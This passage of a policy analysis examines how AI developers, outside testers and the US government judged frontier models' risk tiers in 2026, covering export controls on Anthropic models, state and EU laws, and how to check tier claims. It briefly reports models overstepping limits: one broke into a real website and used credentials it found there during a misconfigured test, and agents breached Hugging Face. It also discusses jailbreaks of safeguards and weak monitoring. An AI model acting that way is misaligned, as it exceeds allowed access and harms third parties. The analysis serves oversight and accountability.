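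Insiders can also act quickly. OpenAI tightened Astra's security within days of its first worrying results, while UK AISI ran out of time before it could test Astra as an agent. But speed is a weaker argument for doing without outside testers than this comparison suggests, because the developer sets the launch date and decides when testers get access. A company can't fairly cite outside testers' unfinished work against them if it gave them too little time.

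Secrecy is a more serious concern, because the details of a working exploit or a route to a pathogen are dangerous in themselves, and every additional tester could leak them. Outside tests can also go wrong in other ways. In one case OpenAI described, Irregular's test environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there. Irregular then paused the evaluations.

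But OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so keeping the work in-house does not remove this danger. Developers also already share sensitive material with outsiders. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra without biology refusals, and under Anthropic's review rules, outsiders get almost everything in the private report. Secrecy is a good reason to limit what the public sees and to choose assessors carefully, but not to go without outside assessors.

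### The case for independent assessment

The obvious argument for outside assessment is that the company profits from the release it is judging. It can set the threshold, choose the test and decide how thoroughly to test, and a small bias at each step would be hard to detect. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, sees outside assessments as a complement to internal ones and thinks developers should choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. Developers would then control the check on their own conflict of interest.

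The record of 2026 only partly supports this argument. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra went further than its outside tester's evidence required, and OpenAI itself cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. These cases don't show a company understating a model's capabilities to get a product out.

Outsiders have added much more when they examined safeguards and reasoning. UK AISI completely broke GPT-5.5's cyber protections, SecureBio reported a much lower refusal figure for Astra than OpenAI did, and METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared in public. This makes sense because a company that admits its safeguards are inadequate has to delay the release. Independent review is therefore most valuable when a company decides whether its safeguards are "sufficient", but outsiders currently have the least influence over that decision.

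Outside testers can also apply the same tests to models from different developers, which is useful because each developer has its own tiers. UK AISI used its cyber tasks to show that two rival models were about equally capable. No company's system card could have shown this as convincingly.

Independent assessment could also earn more public trust, but only if people can see the conditions assessors work under. An assessor whose client approves its posts, picks its staff and controls its access may give a release more credibility than its work warrants. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. This delay is standard practice for security flaws and protects users, but it would be harder to justify for a finding that a model was in the wrong tier,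 since the public would be using the model in the meantime.

### Grading the depth of an audit

"Independently tested" can currently mean anything from a few days with an API to months inside the company. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or companies' financial accounts. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

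A level of this kind shows how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the model is. A shallow audit might find nothing wrong with a dangerous model. Accountants similarly distinguish a limited review, in which they report that they found nothing suspicious, from a full audit, which supports a positive opinion.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a model and a questionnaire under a non-disclosure agreement, would rank near the lower end of such a scale. The embedded pilots go deeper in some respects, because assessors can see training records and internal tests. But the pilots are short and OpenAI decides what assessors may see, so they are far from verification that could withstand deception.

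Other proposals would make audits easier to compare. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove. For Astra, such a claim might be that no outsider can obtain a working exploit for a hardened browser with less than a specified amount of effort. An assessor could test this claim much more directly than a statement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk.

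Developers could tie these levels to their risk tiers. A model at High might need a time-limited audit before release, and one at Critical might need a deeper audit with access to training and monitoring records. The audit would have to finish before executives approved the release, and the policy would have to specify what happens after a bad result, such as a delay until the same assessor has retested the safeguards. Under such a rule, UK AISI's failure to verify the repair to GPT-5.5 would have delayed the release. Apollo warns that if findings have little influence on decisions, embedded evaluations "may not amount to much".

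## When governments delay or condition a release

Unlike outside testers, the US government can stop a release. In June 2026 it forced two Anthropic models off the market with an export-control directive. Two weeks later, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. These steps don't follow from either company's own risk tiers, and the government published very little about its reasons.

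### The executive order of 2 June

Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered officials to design a review process for frontier models. His order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave them 60 days to produce a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". This designation is in effect a government risk tier with a secret threshold. A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

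Under the order, government access lasts "up to 30 days" and ends when the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. News reports often describe this period as the month before public release, but public release would normally come later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. It also sets no minimum length for the government's review.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be a covered frontier model on those grounds.

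Section 3, which sets up the review, does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to what officials can do under Section 3. Another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It also told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

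Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials called Anthropic on Friday 12 June. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day, cites an administration official who said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

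At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, although the directive restricted only foreign access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

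The government gave Anthropic little evidence at first. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, and officials had described a possible jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

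Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The company had not mentioned in its first statement that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

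Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the public evidence favours Anthropic's. Ma (2026) reported in Fortune that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said it was not geared towards offensive use. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". However, Anthropic chose the comparisons, which show that other models could match the reported examples but don't prove that the technique couldn't have unlocked anything worse.

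Officials also gave several reasons for the restriction, and each implied a different remedy. If the jailbreak was the problem, Anthropic could fix it with a better filter. But an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which Anthropic could not do. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything. Without a written finding, Anthropic could not be sure what would end the restriction, and other developers could not learn how to avoid one.

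The government was reacting to a report that a safeguard had failed, not to new evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic's risk tiers do not appear to have played any part. The company's main policy has no cyber tier, and the NSA's threshold was not due until August.

The restriction ended in two stages. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

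By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

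The new classifier probably helped, but the government has not said what standard it had to meet. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which is odd if filters were the main concern. The government seems to have cared at least as much about who could use the model as about how well the filters worked.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its initial launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group it described as trusted partners. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested the limited launch.

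Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of about 20 partners. If so, OpenAI had given the government a veto over its first customers, which goes further than helping to choose partners under the order.

OpenAI did not report the evidence or reasons behind the request. The model's risk tier doesn't explain the request, because OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity and had been releasing High models to the public since February. The company said Sol was below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol had found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit on its own.

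OpenAI attributed the phased release partly to its own uncertainty, acknowledging that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. It might therefore not have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June even if the government had made no request.

According to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July after working closely with the government. The release ended the 13-day preview, and no published finding explains what changed in that time.

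OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, but the company had just seen Anthropic lose its two newest models after failing to satisfy a government request. The policy researcher De Mooy (2026) suspected in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers were complying because resisting would be worse for them. OpenAI said it had agreed because this was the best route to a wider release within weeks. It didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

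### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August, officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). But the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and uninvited companies did not know what it contained (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

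Public information about the framework comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework describes a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. A company has to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Several officials take part in the review, and no single agency is in charge.

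Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models gives more relevant results than testing early versions, but it leaves developers less time to fix any problems the government finds.

The framework excludes open models, although a review before release matters most for them because nobody can withdraw them later. The government could pull Fable 5 only because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran it.

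The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reported on 9 September in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

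The public may also be learning less from CAISI than before. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

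Outsiders can't look up which models the NSA has designated, how long their reviews took or what the reviewers concluded. If a developer announced that its model had "completed government review", readers would not know what the review involved or whether a model could fail it.

### The request about cryptography

In December, the government's involvement extended beyond releases to research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

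On 5 December, the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

This case is closer to the GPT-5.6 request than to the export directive, since nothing public suggests that the NSA issued a legal order. It also didn't involve a published company tier. OpenAI's cyber tiers cover breaking into systems, so a mathematical weakness in an encryption method doesn't fit them neatly, although it could affect every system that uses the method.

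Few organisations can match the NSA's expertise here, but it has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, and undisclosed weaknesses can help it intercept them. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause would delay the replacement of weak encryption while others found the same flaws.

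### What the laws require

Unlike the executive order, several laws place duties on developers, and those duties are public in advance. But none of the three state laws sets a level of cyber or CBRN capability at which a developer must restrict a model.

California's SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. If a developer promises not to publicly release models above a certain risk tier, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. A developer with a vaguer framework has less to comply with, even if its models are just as dangerous.

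New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also relies on published frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Because the act applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. The fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that expects a profitable launch.

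Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect on the same day, but adds annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to require them for large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit can reveal that a company ignored its own rules, but often only months after the release. The audits will also be less useful if they cover only procedure.

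The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess cyber offence and CBRN risks, and to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do.

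A signatory still defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it may go ahead with a model only if it judges that the risks are within that level. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision.

The code requires independent external evaluations in addition to the developer's own, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception could cover many routine updates, so compliance with the code doesn't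 guarantee that outsiders tested a particular model.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

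| Rules | Who sets the capability tiers | What restrictions they require | Independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order | The NSA, in secret | None by law | Voluntary government review |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | Those in its own framework | None required, but it must disclose any third-party role |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | Those in its own framework | No annual audit |
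| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Those in its own framework | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | The developer, within the code's rules | No release unless it finds the risk acceptable | External evaluation, with exceptions |

None of these rules would have settled the dispute over Fable 5. The state laws could have shown whether Anthropic had followed its own framework. The EU code would have required the company to justify its safeguards, but it does not specify how serious a jailbreak must be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It scores how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to find and how easily someone could turn it into an attack. A government could adopt such a scale and publish the score at which it would act.

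Congress is considering stronger rules. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy.

### Government review as independent assessment

A government makes no money from a model's launch, so it doesn't share the developer's most obvious conflict of interest. It also knows things private testers don't, such as how foreign intelligence services attack computer networks and how nuclear weapons work. It could use that knowledge to assess the nuclear risks that OpenAI stopped tracking closely, but the June order covers only cyber capabilities.

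The other main advantage is the power to act. When UK testers could not confirm that OpenAI had repaired GPT-5.5's safeguards, they had no power to delay the model. The Commerce Department, by contrast, cut off everyone's access to two Anthropic models in an afternoon. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, acting within hours could have prevented serious attacks, and waiting for a full written report might have been a mistake.

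That defence of speed applies much better to the first day or two than to the next two weeks. Once the models were offline, the government had time to give Anthropic its evidence in writing and to publish at least a summary. Anthropic said the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it argued that a narrow jailbreak was too weak a reason for a recall, and that applying the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Every safeguard in the industry has some narrow jailbreaks, so this objection is strong unless the government had evidence it hasn't published.

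Officials replied that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns. Supporters of review argue more generally that governments have examined technologies with civilian and military uses for decades. Even De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, called review before release reasonable in principle. Publishing the exact benchmarks could also reveal to attackers which abilities the government fears most, and would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold.

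The government can explain its rules and decisions without disclosing its tests or revealing how to carry out an attack. De Mooy points out that export-control rules for encryption published the key lengths that triggered them, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA could similarly name the kinds of cyber capability that bring a model under the rules. De Mooy also wants a firm time limit on reviews, with release as the default when it expires. She calls for written reasons for any restriction, a right of appeal, and yearly public figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews.

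A government that is independent of the developer may still be influenced by politics. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Officials had a real report of a jailbreak, so the dispute doesn't show that the decision was a punishment. But without published criteria, outsiders can't rule out that it was, or check whether a company on better terms with the White House would have been treated the same way.

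The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, which raises a related problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centres have secure facilities and staff who already work with these agencies, and their contracts limit work for other clients, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Because the centres depend on the government, they are a better check on technical mistakes than on political pressure.

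## How to check a tier claim from public documents

An outsider can check part of a tier claim using the developer's framework, the model's system card and anything outside testers have published. The table lists seven checks in a practical order, with the tier's definition before the test scores because the scores mean little without it.

| Check | What would settle it | What is usually missing | How a failure would show |
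| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the framework version in force on the release date | A dated copy and a changelog | Older copies, or a separate compliance framework for the same risk | The developer relies on wording it adopted after the tests |
| Find the declared tier | A plain statement for each risk | Which part of the definition the model met | Vague wording, or no mention of a risk the framework covers |
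| List the tests and who ran them | Scores, testers, number of attempts, and a trigger set beforehand | Failed attempts, and the score that would have changed the decision | No test addresses the hardest part of the definition |
| Compare the tested model with the released one | A named and dated snapshot for each test | What the developer changed afterwards | Two passages disagree, or a later snapshot scores much higher |
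| Match promised safeguards to reported ones | An entry in the system card for every promise | Proof that the safeguards were running for all users | A promised safeguard is absent or covers only some users |
| Look for redactions, late documents and edits | Documents out by launch day, with a log of changes | Reasons for redactions, and the original text | The launch comes first, or a conclusion changes without notice |
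| Look for an outside body that agrees | A test of the same risk on the same model, published freely | The terms of access | The outside test covers another risk, or the developer controlled the text |

The framework version matters because a tier can keep its name while its definition changes, as Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold did in 2026. The wording of the declaration matters too, because "cannot rule out", "treat as" and "meets" are different claims. Only "meets" means the developer is saying that the model has the capability.

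A test can also change while keeping its name. When Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic considers differences of this size unimportant, and they probably are, but a reader who compares an old score with a new one could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

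A test may appear in one system card and be missing from the next. For example, Anthropic plans to drop its test of whether a model can evade DNA-order screening, because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work biologically. It announced this in advance, so the test's absence from a later card would not be suspicious in itself.

### Why "not reached" is harder to check

A developer needs only one good example to show that a model has reached a tier. If Astra breaks into a hardened browser once without expert help, it has that ability, however often it fails elsewhere. To show that a model has not reached a tier, the developer has to argue that it would still fail in attempts nobody has made, with better prompts, better tools or a more skilful team.

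Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with probability p of success, and all of them fail. The chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting it to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After five failed attempts and no successes, the chance that any one attempt succeeds could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. After 20 failures it could be 14%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300. Few developers can arrange 300 expert attempts at designing a weapon. Real attempts also aren't independent, so if the testers all miss the same trick, more attempts won't help.

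Testing errors also tend to push results towards "not reached". Leaked answers can raise a score, but broken tools, refusals and short time limits all lower it. A developer that wrongly rules out a tier may not find out until someone misuses the model, whereas customers soon complain if it wrongly declares one.

An article on gentic.news argues that this gap in measurement biases biological findings towards "not crossed", and suggests intermediate warning levels so that weaker evidence would be enough to trigger precautions. Anthropic has already done something similar informally by giving Mythos 5 expanded safeguards without placing it in the higher tier. But with a formal warning level, outsiders would know when the company had to act, and the company would find it harder to drop the precautions later.

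One of Anthropic's reporting rules makes the problem worse because it lets the company say less about whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. This reasonably saves effort, but it leaves readers with less evidence about capability just when the model is becoming more dangerous.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the higher biological threshold

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon.

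The policy version and the declared tier are both easy to establish. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy was in force, and the Frontier Compliance Framework also applies. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the same CB-2 definition for both documents.

The tests are harder to judge. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a task with help from Mythos 5.2. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

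Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours allowed. The same calculation for Opus 5.5 gives about 4.2 times. If the graders are right, that is a large gain in speed, but a model can save a team weeks without replacing a specialist, which is what CB-2 is about.

Anthropic's better evidence is that no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A team with an unworkable plan still needs someone who can fix it. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing superficially relevant papers and overrating small variations on existing work.

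Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but asks what higher number would have. The objection is strong because, if 3 out of 10 is too low, a reader can't tell whether 5 would be enough or whether Anthropic would find another reason to say the threshold wasn't crossed.

The system card for Mythos 5.1 allows a partial check on whether the model crossed CB-2. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. A score of 4 is close to the definition of CB-2, and Anthropic reported that no expert had yet given one to any model. Several 4s would be hard to reconcile with "not crossed", but the company did not say how many would show that the threshold had been crossed. Its panels were also small. Two of the three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while the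 third gave it 0.

An exercise with Mythos 5.1 also produced some contrary evidence. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' work from the generalist teams' work, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organiser, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario.

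That sounds worryingly like the start of CB-2. But the specialists were not necessarily world-leading, and they still noticed technical problems that the model missed. All the teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how well the generalists would have done without it.

The Mythos 5.2 teams ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic linked these to its products and tools and said they were not necessarily due to the model's abilities. This weakens the finding, because a well-funded weapons team would try to fix its tools, and the exercise may therefore have understated what the model can do.

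**The tested model.** METR (2026) examined an early snapshot of the model for its effect on AI research and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before the release. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That result doesn't apply to biology, but the gap shows that a developer can have weeks to change a model after an outside test.

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 contradicts itself about which snapshot was tested. One passage says that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot. A later passage says that only the automated CB-2 tests did, while the red-teaming, uplift trials and automated CB-1 tests used an earlier snapshot with its harmlessness training removed. Using the earlier snapshot made sense because the final one refused too many questions. But someone who read only the first passage would wrongly conclude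 that the expert evidence, which mattered most, came from the final snapshot. For Mythos 5.2, too, readers should check which snapshot produced each result.

The difference between snapshots can be large. Epoch AI found that the published cyber scores for Claude Mythos Preview came from two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic released to its partners. It suggested that confusion between the two was one reason some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5.

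**Safeguards.** According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards for general use, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes. For safeguards the announcement doesn't describe, the ASL-3 protections are a useful checklist, since Anthropic's policy requires at least these for a CB-1 model.

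A reader can confirm that Anthropic reports these measures, but not that they are always running. The company's biology filters were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year, and a reader comparing documents would have missed it.

The Mythos 5.2 card was available on launch day. Anthropic's fuller argument about biological risk is older and appears in its August Risk Report, which covers models only as of 15 July. In that report, Anthropic calls one model "Model 2", and readers need a key to match such names to products. METR provided a key for its own later report on Anthropic, in which "Model 3 Early" is the snapshot of Mythos 5.2 that METR had tested.

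Edits made after release can change a system card's conclusions. On 25 June, 16 days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. The original wording was probably a drafting error, and Anthropic logged the correction. But the company treats the two as different levels. With Mythos 5.1, it announced a move from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. Anyone who cites a system card should therefore note the date of the copy they used.

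Safeguards can also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August change that made the June card's account of the model's biology filter outdated.

**Outside agreement.** METR tested Mythos 5.2 only on AI research. It worked unpaid and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed off. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its results appear in the card's alignment chapter. Mowshowitz agreed with the biological finding after reading Anthropic's evidence, but he ran no new tests, so he could check the reasoning but not whether the experiments were run properly.

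The CB-2 finding is plausible because the gains look modest, the plans scored poorly for feasibility, and experts have reported similar weaknesses in several models. But the public evidence doesn't show how far below the threshold the model is. Mowshowitz also doubts this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

A tier claim is easier to check when the threshold includes a number, as Anthropic's does for automated AI research. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below that threshold partly because it saw no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR later estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is still below the threshold. The two sides can argue about whether the speed-up has reached 2, but they have no equivalent figure for biology.

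### The same checks on GPT-6 Astra

The next table marks how much an outsider can find for each check. The right-hand column concerns only Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity.

| Check | Mythos 5.2 | Astra | What outsiders can find about Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework version | Public | Public | The April 2025 framework, since the update was not ready |
| Declared tier | Public | Partly public | Critical, but not which of the two conditions it met |
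| Tests and testers | Partly public | Partly public | Successful attacks, but not the number of targets or failures |
| Tested and released model | Partly public | Partly public | Some details of the tests, but not their individual dates |
| Safeguards | Partly public | Partly public | A detailed list, but no published standard for Critical |
| Redactions and edits | Partly public | Partly public | A warning added after launch, but not the internal Safeguards Report |
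| Outside agreement | Unavailable for biology | Partly public | Strong results from Irregular, but no success on fully hardened targets |

Astra's rating has gaps in almost every row, but it is easier to accept than the finding on Mythos 5.2. If OpenAI's account of the browser attack is accurate, many of the unreported failures don't matter, though they would matter a lot if OpenAI had declared the model below Critical.

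The claim that Astra's safeguards are sufficient is about what attackers can't do, so it has the same weakness as the claim that a tier was "not reached".

### Studies and scorecards

Most published scorecards rate companies on the same questions. This makes the companies comparable, but doesn't show whether each one followed its own framework.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises that 16 companies had made to the US government into a scoring rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which means the researchers found no qualifying disclosure. Those companies may still have had security in place, so the study measures openness as well as compliance.

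The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked independent experts to grade seven companies on 33 indicators, including risk assessment and governance, for its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with biological or cyber attacks. The overall grades combine many topics, so the notes on individual indicators are more useful for checking a single tier claim.

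A narrower approach is to examine the system cards themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, looking at how transparent and verifiable the documents are. CAISS is the research institute's Centre for AI Security and Safety, which is unrelated to the US government body with a similar name. The centre did not test the models, which were offline at the time. This method can reveal a missing detail or a change in reporting, but it cannot show whether the reported results are true.

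### Disputes over missing and late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking promises it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including some by outside testers.

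Google's answer addresses whether the tests took place, but not whether the public could see the results in time. People were already using the model, so labeling it "experimental" did little to reduce their need for the results.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that the model was not at the frontier and therefore didn't need one. The company's own classification thus determines whether outsiders get the evidence they would need to question that classification, though this may be a sensible way to limit paperwork.

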